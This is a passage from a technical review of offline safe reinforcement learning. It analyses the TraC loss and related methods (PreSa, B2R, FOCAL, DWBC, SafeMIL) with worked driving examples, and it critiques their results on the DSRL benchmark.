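This is behaviour cloning with positive and negative weights that shrink as the policy learns to separate the two sets. Training starts from a copy of the reference policy, so every score is 0 and every sigmoid is 0.5. The first update therefore points in the same direction as it would under the unstable objective, apart from the weights and the discount, but later updates differ. Once a collision's score has fallen to −2, its sigmoid is 0.12, and it has about a quarter of its initial influence. If the score rises to 2 instead, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the update pushes against the collision more strongly. The loss can't fall below zero, but if the policy separates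 the two sets perfectly, the loss can keep falling towards zero at an ever slower rate.

In PreSa, Gong and colleagues use the same kind of score but replace the log loss with $1-\sigma(z)$ for safe segments and $\sigma(z)$ for unsafe ones. They also subtract the average score over the data, as some methods for language models do. Without the set weights, a segment's influence is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which approaches zero when $z$ is very high or very low. A collision with a score of 5 has an influence of 0.993 under the log loss but 0.007 in PreSa. This limits the damage from a mislabelled segment, but the policy also nearly stops learning from a real collision that it badly misclassifies.

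Within one trajectory, the coefficient $c(\tau)$ is the same for every step, so training on a trajectory with a single swerve into a barrier also lowers the probability of the good actions around it. Different changes to the policy can also produce the same classifier score. In a 200-step drive with one such swerve, $\alpha = 0.2$ and no discount, a score of −2 requires the log ratios to add up to −10. The policy can make the swerve about 22,000 times less likely and leave the other actions unchanged, or make each of the 200 actions about 5% less likely. The classifier scores both changes equally, but only the first reliably prevents the crash.

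### A high score is relative to the reference

A trajectory with a higher score than another is not necessarily more likely under the policy, because the score also depends on the trajectory's log-probability under the reference policy. The PreSa paper contains a lemma that a high score means the policy is likely to produce the trajectory. In it, Gong and colleagues write the score as the trajectory's log-probability under the policy, minus the offset, plus "constants" that include the reference term. This term stays fixed while the policy changes, so the direction of each update is correct, but it differs from one trajectory to another.

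Suppose a rare recovery manoeuvre has probability 0.01 under the reference policy and 0.02 under the trained policy, so its log ratio is 0.69. The probability of an ordinary lane-keeping action falls from 0.90 to 0.85, which gives a log ratio of −0.06. The manoeuvre has the higher score, although the trained policy is more than forty times as likely to keep its lane.

With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both 1, the exact meaning of the score is easy to state. The probabilities of the starting state and the transitions are the same for both policies and cancel, which leaves

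$$e^{z_\theta(\tau)} = \frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma(z_\theta(\tau)) = \frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{P_\theta(\tau) + P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}$$

If a fair coin decides whether the policy or the reference drives, and an observer sees only the resulting trajectory, the sigmoid is the probability that the policy was driving. TraC treats this as the probability that the trajectory is desirable, so it trains the policy to be more likely than the reference to produce desirable trajectories and less likely to produce undesirable ones. A smaller $\alpha$ moves the probability closer to 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a trajectory that is 1,000 times likelier under the policy than under the reference gets a probability of only 0.80.

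For safety, the distinction matters most when a bad action was common in the logged data. If the reference policy tailgates 40% of the time and training halves that rate, the log ratio is negative and the classifier correctly labels tailgating as undesirable, but the car still tailgates 20% of the time.

A guarantee that Gong and colleagues prove for PreSa has the same gap. It compares the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct labels in the training data with the average on new segments from the same source. Two terms bound the difference. One depends on the number of labelled segments and is about 0.01 for 20,000 segments at 95% confidence. The other grows with the flexibility of the policy network. They conclude that, with high confidence, a policy that passes the test on the log will remain safe in use. But the new segments in the theorem come from the drivers who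 produced the log, not from the trained policy, so the result is about how well the policy classifies other people's driving and does not directly cover the states that its own driving will reach.

### What the best classifier would learn

For equally weighted sets, as Hoang and colleagues showed, a classifier free to give any score does best when its odds equal $P_d(\tau)/P_u(\tau)$, the ratio of a trajectory's frequencies in the desirable and undesirable sets. TraC's set weights multiply this ratio by $\lambda_d N_d/(\lambda_u N_u)$, which is $\eta$. Leaving the individual weights $w$ aside, the ideal score is therefore

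$$z^*(\tau) = \log \eta + \log \frac{P_d(\tau)}{P_u(\tau)}$$

The constant $\log\eta$ shifts the dividing line. At $\eta = 0.25$, the value Gong and colleagues used for BulletGym and the driving tasks, it is −1.39, so a trajectory must be four times as frequent in the desirable set as in the undesirable set before its score reaches 0. The formula holds only when the losses are summed over all trajectories. Averaging them within each set first changes the constant to $\log(\lambda_d/\lambda_u)$, which also depends on the sizes of the sets.

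A policy can't always match these scores, because its probabilities must add up to 1. With $\gamma = 1$, dividing the score by $\alpha$ and taking the exponential gives the ratio $P_\theta(\tau)/P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$. Its average over trajectories from the reference is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{z_\theta(\tau)/\alpha}\right] = \sum_\tau P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, \frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau) = 1$$

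provided that the reference gives some probability to everything the policy might do. With a discount below 1, the average is at most 1. Nothing forces the ideal scores $z^*$ to satisfy this condition.

In this example, each episode has a single decision, at the amber light. Drivers braked 80% of the time in the desirable set and 20% of the time in the undesirable set, and the reference, cloned from both, brakes 50% of the time. With $\eta$ and $\alpha$ both 1, the best classifier gives odds of 4 to 1 for braking and 1 to 4 for driving on. To produce these scores, a policy would have to brake with probability 0.5 × 4 = 2 and drive on with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The average in the formula above would be 2.125.

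| | Best classifier | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that braking is desirable | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Probability that driving on is desirable | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Share of episodes in which the car brakes | none implied | 0.89 |

The policy with the lowest loss brakes 89% of the time. Its classifier score for braking can't exceed 2/3, because even a car that always brakes does so only twice as often as the reference. Its score for driving on comes close to the ideal, because the probability of driving on can always fall further. The policy also brakes more often than the good drivers did, so it does not simply clone the desirable set.

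The temperature $\alpha$ controls the size of this exaggeration. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the same data lead to a policy that drives on about once in 2,000 episodes, although the good drivers did so once in five. A smaller $\alpha$ shrinks each score, so the policy has to move further from the reference to reach the same score. This makes the policy safer if the recorded difference between the sets is real, and in Gong and colleagues' tests a lower $\alpha$ did go with lower cost. But if the difference is an accident of the sample, the policy exaggerates that too.

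A policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state as well as over whole trajectories, which stops the classifier from using the situation as evidence. A separate classifier could learn that an easy start is a sign of a good drive and score every such drive highly. A policy can't do this, because raising the probability of one action lowers that of the others. If the reference gives the two actions available from an easy start equal probability, and both have led to desirable drives equally often, the loss is lowest when the policy keeps their probabilities equal.

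Hard starts are more of a problem. Suppose both recorded actions have led only to undesirable drives. If no other actions exist, the policy can't make both rarer. The loss is then lowest when the policy always takes one of the two, and the labels give no reason to prefer either. If other actions exist, the policy can lower the probability of both recorded actions and raise that of an action no driver tried.

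Hejna and colleagues found a similar gap in learning from comparisons. In their example, people compare only the first two of three actions and have no overall preference between them. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, even though the second policy mostly takes an action that nobody has judged. TraC is less prone to this problem because each action's score depends on the reference. With evenly mixed labels and $\eta = 1$, keeping the recorded actions at their reference probabilities gives a lower loss than shifting their probability to the third action.

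That protection weakens when $\eta$ is below 1. At $\eta = 0.25$, a stretch of ordinary driving that appears equally often in both sets has an ideal score of −1.39. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and no discount, the policy should be 1,024 times less likely than the reference to produce it. Spread evenly over a 50-step segment, this reduces the probability of each action by about 13%, and over 200 steps by about 3%. The lost probability has to go to other actions, some of them absent from both sets. The loss favours this shift, although the network's limited flexibility and the short training may prevent most of it in practice.

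### From probabilities to squared errors

Steering and throttle are continuous, so a policy gives a probability density over actions. Gong and colleagues use a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a fixed width. The network outputs only its centre, $\mu_\theta(s)$. For a Gaussian with variance $v$,

$$\log \pi_\theta(a|s) = -\frac{\|a - \mu_\theta(s)\|^2}{2v} + \text{constant}$$

Their code computes the log-probability as minus the squared error, $-\|a - \mu_\theta(s)\|^2$, which corresponds to a variance of one half without the constant. Dropping the constant is harmless, because the policy and the reference have the same one and it cancels in the ratio. TraC's score becomes a comparison of squared errors:

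$$z_\theta(\tau) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \Big( \|a_t - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s_t)\|^2 - \|a_t - \mu_\theta(s_t)\|^2 \Big)$$

A trajectory scores above 0 if the policy predicts its actions better than the reference does, after discounting. Only the ratio of $\alpha$ to the Gaussian's assumed variance affects the score, so changing the variance is equivalent to rescaling the temperature $\alpha$.

Suppose the recorded action is 0.5, the reference predicts 0.3 and the policy predicts 0.45. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.0025, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ the step adds 0.2 × 0.0375 = 0.0075 to the score. A single step gives a probability of 0.502, barely above 0.5. Over 200 identical steps without a discount, the score is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the 200 steps count as much as 86.6 undiscounted ones, so the score is about 0.65 and the probability is 0.66.

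These scores have an upper limit. If the policy predicted every action perfectly, each step would add 0.008, and 200 steps would give a score of 1.6, or a probability of 0.83. A good drive that the reference already reproduces exactly can't score above 0, so the classifier never gives it a probability above 0.5. This does little harm, because the cloning gradient is zero at a perfect prediction and the policy has nothing to correct. Scores for undesirable drives have no lower limit, since the policy can always move further from a recorded action.

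The squared error also distorts the push away from bad actions. Its gradient is proportional to the distance between the predicted and recorded actions, so among bad actions with the same score, those furthest from the prediction push the policy hardest. If the prediction matches a bad action, the push is zero. A policy with a single bell curve also can't represent a choice between two good options. If some good drivers passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, cloning them centres the curve between the two paths.

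### Why length matters

The score is a sum, so longer trajectories reach high or low values with smaller differences at each step. Return to the drivers who steer at 0.5 and 0.3, and let the reference steer at 0.4. Suppose each driver does the same thing at every step, the two trajectories count equally, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and there is no discount. The unstable objective sent the steering value to infinity. TraC's loss has a finite optimum, but its position depends on the number of steps:

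| Steps in each trajectory | Steering value with the lowest loss | Probability for the good drive | Probability for the bad drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

With 200-step segments, the policy ends slightly beyond the good driver, and the push away from the bad one has largely faded. With 50 steps, the policy is already further from the good driver than the reference was, so the good drive's probability falls below 0.5. With 10 steps, the scores stay close to 0, the push remains strong and the policy overshoots by 0.35. Shortening the segments therefore has a similar effect to lowering the temperature. Without a discount, multiplying $\alpha$ by four would exactly offset cutting the segments to a quarter of their length.

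Gong and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ both for whole trajectories in BulletGym and for quarter-length segments in the driving tasks. In SafetyGym, where episodes are longer than in BulletGym, they used 0.1, which is the right direction for a length adjustment. PreSa trains on segments and uses a temperature of 1.0 for its safety scores in BulletGym, five times TraC's value. The tasks differ in too many other ways to tell whether these settings compensate for length.

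A discount reduces the dependence on length but creates another imbalance. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the step weights add up to less than 100 however long the trajectory is, so a 1,000-step episode counts only slightly more than a 500-step one. The weights also fall over time, so the 200th step counts for about an eighth as much as the first. A crash near the end of a long episode has little effect on the score, and the update mainly changes how the car drives at the start. Gong and colleagues avoided this imbalance in the driving tasks by setting $\gamma$ to 1.

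Trajectories within one dataset can differ in length too. If a crash ends an episode after 20 steps, a difference of 0.0075 per step adds up to 0.15, which gives a probability of 0.54. The same difference per step over a 200-step drive gives 0.82. The longer drive has more influence at first, because its gradient adds up ten times as many steps, but its influence fades sooner. Dividing each score by the number of steps would remove the dependence on length. It would also shrink the scores, so the temperature would need to be much higher, and the sigmoid of the score would no longer be the probability that the policy rather than the reference was driving.

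## Results on the offline safety benchmark

Gong and colleagues tested TraC on all 38 tasks of DSRL. Each task pairs a recorded dataset with the simulator it came from, so a method learns from the log alone and researchers then run the finished policy to see how it behaves. The tasks belong to three families:

- SafetyGym has 21 tasks. In 16 of them, a simulated car or a simple point-shaped robot carries out errands such as pressing buttons or pushing objects while avoiding hazards. The other five put a speed limit on robots that run, hop or swim.
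- BulletGym has 8 tasks, in which a ball, a car, a drone or a four-legged robot either runs or moves in a circle. Episodes are shorter than in SafetyGym.
- MetaDrive has 9 driving tasks, which combine easy, medium and hard roads with sparse, average and dense traffic.

Every method trains with three cost budgets and three random seeds, and each resulting policy runs for 20 episodes. The published figure for one task therefore averages 180 episodes. It has two parts:

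$$\text{reward} = \frac{R_\pi - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}} \qquad\qquad \text{cost} = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}$$

Here $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average return and total cost, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns in the log. A task counts as safe if the normalized cost is at most 1. In the earlier example of six drives, returns ran from 10 to 110 and the budget was 10, so a policy with an average return of 70 and an average cost of 8 would have a normalized reward of 0.6 and a normalized cost of 0.8. A safe policy often can't reach a normalized reward of 1, because the highest return in the log may come from an unsafe trajectory. A negative normalized reward means the policy's average return was below the lowest return in the log.

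### TraC and its competitors

The table gives average reward and cost for TraC and five other methods. BCQ-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to a standard offline learner, so it represents the min-max approach. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) is a sequence model that takes the desired return and the remaining cost as inputs. B2R, by Su and colleagues, uses the same kind of model but shifts the cost numbers of all safe trajectories to start at the budget.

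| Method | SafetyGym | BulletGym | MetaDrive | Safe tasks (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all data | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 7 |
| Cloning safe data only | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |
| TraC | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 34 |
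| B2R | 0.42 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.62 | 35 |

TraC starts from a policy cloned from all the data, so the difference between those two rows is a fair measure of what the classification stage adds. In BulletGym, the classification stage cut the average cost from 3.36 to 0.52 times the budget and lowered reward by only 0.03. On the driving tasks, it cut cost by almost three-quarters and raised reward.

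TraC's advantage over cloning only the safe data is less consistent. In SafetyGym, both methods were safe on 17 of the 21 tasks, and TraC earned slightly more reward at a higher cost. TraC was clearly better in BulletGym, where it had higher reward and lower cost, and in MetaDrive, where it earned almost three times the reward at a similar cost.

Some of that gain in MetaDrive probably comes from the choice of data. TraC's desirable set contained only the quarter of the safe drives with the highest returns, while the clone copied both slow and fast safe drives. A clone trained only on that quarter would show how much the classifier contributes beyond this selection, but Gong and colleagues did not include one. The closest test is their version of TraC trained on desirable trajectories alone, which earned high rewards at fairly low cost on three tasks.

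Some tasks met or missed the budget narrowly. Three of the safe-data clone's seven failures were over budget by 10% or less, and four of TraC's 34 successes used more than 90% of the budget. One of those four is AntCircle, where TraC's average cost was 0.91 ± 0.39, so some runs exceeded the budget. TraC's lead of 34 safe tasks to 31 could therefore shrink or grow with new random seeds.

CDT earned more reward than TraC in SafetyGym and BulletGym, but its average cost was slightly over the limit in both. In MetaDrive, its average reward was 0.42 across all nine tasks, but 0.29 without the two on which it was unsafe.

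BCQ-Lag was safe on only 8 tasks. BEAR-Lag, which also uses a Lagrange multiplier, was safe on all 9 driving tasks, but its average reward on them was 0.02, barely better than that of the worst recorded drives.

### The four failures

All four tasks on which TraC exceeded the budget are in SafetyGym: CarCircle1, CarCircle2, SwimmerVelocity and HalfCheetahVelocity. They seem to have different causes.

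Every method, including that of Su and colleagues, failed on the two CarCircle tasks. Even behavior cloning on only safe trajectories reached 3.38 times the budget on CarCircle2. Su and colleagues attribute the failures to the datasets, saying that high rewards go together with unsafe actions and that there are too few examples of the precise control needed to keep a car inside a narrow safe area.

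The data can't be the whole explanation for HalfCheetahVelocity, in which a two-legged robot runs under a speed limit:

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all data | 0.97 | 13.10 |
| Cloning safe data only | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| CDT | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| TraC | 0.96 | 2.50 |
| B2R | 0.95 | 0.00 |

On HalfCheetahVelocity, three methods learned from the same log to run fast within the cost limit. TraC removed most of its starting policy's excess cost but ended well above the limit. One possible reason is that TraC is kept close to a policy cloned from all the data, which here had 13 times the allowed cost. However, TraC also started far over the limit on the similar task HopperVelocity, at 6.39, and reduced its cost to 0.98. On SwimmerVelocity, as on HalfCheetahVelocity, TraC ended over the limit, at 3.21, while CDT and B2R stayed within it.

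### Two versions of the driving results

TraC's driving results changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, Gong and colleagues reported an average reward of 0.35 and a cost of 0.05. In the later version, the reward is 0.53 and the cost is 0.55. On the medium road with average traffic, the reward rose from 0.32 to 0.74 and the cost from 0.06 to 0.58.

The policies in both versions are safe by the benchmark's standard, but they drive very differently. The earlier one leaves nearly all its budget unused, much like the over-cautious policies that TraC was meant to improve on. The later one uses about half the budget and earns far more reward. The change also matters for comparisons with later methods, because other researchers may have copied the earlier figures. The later version also has a smaller discrepancy, giving the average cost on BulletGym as 0.52 in its summary and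 0.55 in its full results.

### What the pretraining contributes

TraC uses a policy cloned from the whole log both as the starting point of training and as the reference policy in the score. Gong and colleagues ran two tests in BulletGym that help to separate these roles. In the first, they left out the pretraining. In the second, they replaced the reference with a uniform distribution, which gives every action the same probability in every state, but presumably still started the policy from the clone.

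| Task | TraC | Uniform reference | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle | 0.47 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 4.73 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| AntRun | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.10 |
| BallCircle | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.02 / 6.68 |
| BallRun | 0.27 / 0.47 | 0.27 / 0.49 | 0.26 / 0.15 |
| CarCircle | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.81 | −0.01 / 3.81 |
| CarRun | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.66 / 2.62 |
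| DroneCircle | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.61 | −0.27 / 1.79 |
| DroneRun | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.01 | 0.16 / 6.53 |
| Average | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.99 | 0.12 / 2.71 |

Without pretraining, the method mostly stopped working and kept its reward only on BallRun. The drone flying in a circle did worse than the worst recorded flight. The four-legged robot on AntCircle earned no reward and incurred no cost, the same result a robot would get by standing still.

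With the uniform reference, average cost nearly doubled, and Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that the reference keeps the policy close to the data. But almost the whole increase comes from AntCircle. On the other seven tasks, the average cost was 0.45 with either reference. Results on AntCircle are also very uneven, and CDT averaged 1.78 times the budget there, with a spread of 4.33. On these tasks, the cloned starting point mattered a great deal, and the reference term in the score mattered much less.

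The gradient of the loss suggests why. The reference policy affects only how strongly a trajectory pushes the policy, through the sigmoid of the score, and not the direction of the push. With a uniform reference, the score is the policy's discounted squared error multiplied by $-\alpha$, plus a constant. If that constant is 0 and the squared error is 0.05 at every step of a long episode, then with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ the score is about −1 and its sigmoid is 0.27. A desirable trajectory then pushes with strength 0.73 and an undesirable one with strength 0.27, before any weights are applied. With the cloned reference, both start at 0.5. The uniform reference therefore moves TraC towards plain cloning of the desirable set, which may be enough on tasks where the desirable trajectories already show what to do.

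### Sensitivity to the settings

Gong and colleagues also varied the main settings on three tasks, one from each family. Lowering the temperature $\alpha$ reduced cost on AntCircle and on CarPush1, in which a car pushes an object. On the driving task with a medium road and average traffic, raising $\alpha$ mainly reduced reward. A higher temperature keeps the learned policy closer to the reference policy, whose driving is mediocre.

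Changing $\delta$, the lower limit on the trajectory weights, had little effect on either safety or reward. AntCircle's cost stayed between 0.87 and 0.98 as $\delta$ went from 0 to 1.

Changing $\eta$, the balance between the sets, had more effect. On CarPush1, raising it from 0.25 to 2 lowered reward from 0.21 to 0.14 and cost from 0.33 to 0.17. On AntCircle, reward hardly changed, but cost rose from 0.98 to 1.18 at $\eta = 1$, then fell to 0.92 at $\eta = 2$. Gong and colleagues describe the cost as stable, although it exceeded the budget at $\eta = 1$.

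The fall in reward on CarPush1 fits the paper's explanation, that a higher $\eta$ puts less weight on desirable trajectories, better than its formula, in which a higher $\eta$ puts more weight on them. The fall would be expected if the ratio in the formula were written upside down. In that case, the value of 0.25 used for BulletGym and MetaDrive would favour the desirable set instead of the undesirable one, which matters for reproducing the method.

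### Boundary-to-Region supervision

Su and colleagues included TraC among the baselines for B2R. They counted 35 tasks on which B2R was safe, and on 20 of those it had the highest reward of any safe method. B2R failed on CarCircle1 and CarCircle2, as TraC did, and on AntCircle, where B2R's cost was 1.36. B2R had a lower cost than TraC in SafetyGym, mostly because it succeeded on the swimming and running tasks. The two methods were nearly tied in BulletGym.

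The large difference is in MetaDrive, but it is smaller than it first appears. Su and colleagues used TraC's earlier figures, which put B2R ahead by 0.72 to 0.35. Against the later figures, the lead is 0.72 to 0.53, and about half of the original gap disappears. What remains is mostly on easy roads:

| Roads | TraC reward | B2R reward |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 0.76 | 0.91 |
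| Hard | 0.41 | 0.50 |

B2R's case against TraC is that discarding safe trajectories loses useful behaviour. Su and colleagues tested how much B2R itself depends on the quantity of safe data by training it on random subsets, with a budget of 10:

| Share of safe data | BallCircle | DroneCircle | Easy road, sparse traffic | Medium road, average traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.59 / 2.50 | 0.37 / 2.37 | 0.60 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.33 |
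| 20% | 0.61 / 0.88 | 0.44 / 0.78 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.43 / 2.57 |
| 50% | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.26 | 0.59 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.34 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.06 |

They describe the decline as graceful, which is true of the first two tasks down to 20% of the data. On the easy road, the amount of data hardly affected the reward. On the medium road, halving the data lowered the reward by 0.33, and the policy was far over budget with 20% of the data but safe with 5%. More safe data clearly helped on some tasks, but B2R's lead over TraC is greatest on the easy roads, where there is little evidence that the extra data explains the lead. Random subsets also differ from TraC's desirable set, which keeps the trajectories with the highest returns.

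Other tests suggest that the cost shift and the network contribute to B2R's lead. Removing the shift raised cost on nearly all of nine tasks and left reward unchanged. Keeping the unsafe trajectories in the training data also raised costs. Replacing the network's method of encoding step order with a standard one raised costs and lowered rewards on several tasks. TraC uses neither the shift nor a sequence model. Its policy is a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units that takes only the current state as input, so B2R's lead may come partly from using a model that can take the recent past into account.

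Su and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee that B2R will rarely exceed its budget. It assumes that the policy's planned cost stays below the budget by half of a chosen safety margin, and that errors in predicting costs are small. But their proof allows these errors to add up to the whole margin, so it only limits the actual cost to the budget plus half the margin, which is weaker than the stated result. The experiments are therefore better evidence for B2R's safety than the theorem is.

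### Comparisons across papers

TraC also holds up reasonably well against some methods that its authors did not test. Su and colleagues compared B2R with four recent methods on six BulletGym tasks, averaged over three budgets. TraC's results on the same tasks come from their main comparison:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| B2R | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| TraC | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| LSPC | 0.57 | 0.13 |
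| FAWAC | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| OASIS | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| FISOR | 0.41 | 0.48 |

LSPC restricts the policy to a compressed set of actions learned from the safe data. FAWAC gives less weight to actions it estimates are unsafe, and OASIS uses a generative model to reshape the dataset. FISOR estimates which states still allow the policy to avoid every violation. TraC uses a simpler model and earns at least as much reward as each of the four, although LSPC stays much further below the budget.

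Small differences in such tables are weak evidence, because the same baseline can produce different results in different experiments. In the main comparison by Su and colleagues, CDT had a reward of 0.45 and a cost of 0.75 on the medium road with average traffic, which is within the budget. In a separate test with the same nominal budgets, it had a reward of 0.81 and a cost of 1.92, nearly twice the budget. This difference is larger than most of those between TraC and its competitors.

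The budget also varies between papers. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) introduces FOCAL, which, like FISOR, first estimates whether the policy can still avoid every violation from a given state. Training raises the expected reward in states where it can and reduces the expected violation in the rest. FOCAL was safe on all 26 tasks in its evaluation, with budgets of 10 in SafetyGym and 5 in BulletGym and MetaDrive. Under these budgets, CDT's average cost was 2.09 in BulletGym and 1.45 in MetaDrive, compared with 1.04 and 0.80 in the TraC paper.

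FOCAL's perfect record on 26 tasks can't be compared directly with TraC's 34 of 38. FOCAL's stricter budgets make its test harder, but its tasks exclude CarCircle1 and CarCircle2, on which TraC and B2R both failed. Its baselines also don't include TraC or B2R. FOCAL's average reward was 0.54 in BulletGym and 0.35 in MetaDrive, both below TraC's, but a tighter budget would probably lower TraC's reward too.

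### Limits of a simulated test

The benchmark judges safety by cost averaged over several budgets and many episodes. Su and colleagues give separate results for B2R on the easy road with sparse traffic, where its normalized cost was 0.26 with a budget of 10, 1.08 with a budget of 20 and 0.81 with a budget of 40. The average is about 0.7, so the task counts as safe although the policy exceeded the budget of 20. FOCAL's results are also average episode costs, so even within a single budget they do not establish that every state was safe.

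Rare accidents are hard to detect with so few episodes. If a policy crashes once in 100 drives, there is an 82% chance that a test of 20 drives will include no crash. With 180 drives, the chance is still about one in six. Those 180 drives also come from nine separately trained policies, and a company would deploy only one of them.

The simulator also records every cost exactly, so TraC can sort each trajectory without error. A real log may omit near misses or depend on people who disagree about what was dangerous. A policy can also stay within budget and still drive badly if the cost rule leaves something out, such as braking so hard that the car behind has to swerve. DSRL can't detect this because it uses the same rule to label the training data and score the policy.

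The test conditions are also favourable because each policy runs in the simulated task that produced its log, with the same type of road and density of traffic. The benchmark captures the distribution shift that a policy's own errors cause, but not the effect of changes in the road or the other drivers.

Finally, a simulator lets researchers test different settings. Gong and colleagues used different values of $\alpha$, $\eta$, x and y for different families, and their evidence about these settings comes from running the trained policies. The company with a thousand recorded drives can't test settings this way, because it would have to put each candidate policy on the road to find out which is safe. It would need to choose the settings from the log alone, and none of these experiments tests how well TraC performs with settings chosen that way.

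## Separate classifiers that select or weight the training data

In TraC, the policy is its own classifier. The alternative is to score the recorded behaviour with a separate model, then train the policy to clone the behaviour that scores well. People already use this approach to raise reward; percentile cloning, for example, copies only the trajectories with the highest returns. Haroon and Fleming (2026) observe in *Certified Safety Curation* that such methods target task success, ignore safety constraints and rely on hand-tuned thresholds.

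Filtering and weighting both minimise a weighted cloning loss:

$$\min_\pi \sum_{(s,a)} w(s,a)\,\big[-\log \pi(a|s)\big]$$

A filter gives every step of an approved trajectory a weight of 1 and every step of a rejected trajectory a weight of 0, while a weighting method can give each step its own weight. For example, if drivers braked at the amber light half the time, and braking gets a weight of 0.9 and continuing gets 0.1, the policy that best fits the weighted data brakes 90% of the time.

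Unlike in TraC, none of these weights is negative. A low weight makes the policy copy an action less but doesn't push the policy away from it. In the example of the two drivers who steered at 0.5 and 0.3, TraC's loss can move the steering value past the good driver's 0.5, whereas weights of 0.9 and 0.1 put it at 0.48. Weighted cloning is therefore more stable, but it can only change how much each driver's actions count.

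### Weighting steps with a discriminator

Discriminator-weighted behaviour cloning (DWBC), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets its weights from a *discriminator*, a classifier that learns to tell two datasets apart. It suits a company that has a small set of trajectories of known quality and a large mixed log that nobody has labelled. In the original method the small set is good, and the training is a form of *positive-unlabelled learning*. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, turned it round for use as a baseline, so that the small set contains bad trajectories. The loss has the same form in both cases. With $N$ for the bad set, $U$ for the mixed log and $\rho$ for the share of bad behaviour in the mixed log, it is

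$$\mathcal{L}(d) = \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{N}[-\log d] + \mathbb{E}_{U}[-\log(1-d)] - \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{N}[-\log(1-d)]$$

where $d(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a recorded step comes from a bad trajectory. The second term treats the whole mixed log as good. The third term subtracts the bad trajectories' contribution to the second, which leaves the loss on the good ones.

Suppose half the drives in the log are bad, and tailgating makes up 20% of the steps in bad drives and 2% in good ones, so it makes up 11% of the log. A classifier that compared the bad set with the log, giving both equal weight, would assign tailgating a probability of 0.20/(0.20 + 0.11), or 0.65. The corrected loss gives 0.5 × 0.20/0.11, or 0.91. Each step gets the weight $1-d$, so tailgating's share of the weighted data falls from 11% to 2%, the same as its share in good drives. With a perfect discriminator, weighting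 single steps would have the same effect as removing every bad drive and cloning the rest.

A real discriminator falls short of this, and the subtraction can make its training unstable. If $\rho$ is set too high, the classifier can lower its loss without limit by moving $d$ towards 1 for actions that only bad drivers take. This can happen even with the correct $\rho$ at steps that appear in the small bad set but not in the mixed log.

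### Inferring cost from bad trajectories

SafeMIL starts from the same two datasets but estimates a cost for each step. Burnwal and colleagues frame this as *multiple-instance learning*, in which labels apply to groups of items, called bags. A bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. Suppose a depot manager hears only whether anyone complained that day, so each day is a bag of drivers. On Monday, drivers A and B were out and nobody complained. On Tuesday, A, B and C were out and someone did. Because A and B drew no complaints on Monday, C is the likely cause of Tuesday's complaint, even though C has no individual label.

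In SafeMIL, each item is a whole trajectory, and good trajectories are the positive items. A bag of $K$ bad trajectories is negative. A bag of $K$ trajectories from the mixed log contains at least one good trajectory with probability $1-(1-g)^K$, where $g$ is the share of good trajectories in the log. If $g$ is 10%, this probability is 0.10 for a bag of one, 0.57 for a bag of eight and almost 1 for a bag of 128, the size used in the main experiments.

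A network estimates a cost $\hat c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for each step, and the score of a bag is the average discounted cost of its trajectories:

$$\text{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau \in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\, \hat c(s_t,a_t)$$

Training minimises $-\log\sigma(\text{Score}(B_N)-\text{Score}(B_U))$, which pushes the score of a bad bag above that of a mixed one. The policy then clones the mixed log, weighting each trajectory by $e^{-\hat C(\tau)/\beta}$, where $\hat C(\tau)$ is its estimated cost. With $\beta = 0.5$, as in the experiments, a trajectory with an estimated cost of 1 gets about seven times the weight of one with an estimated cost of 2.

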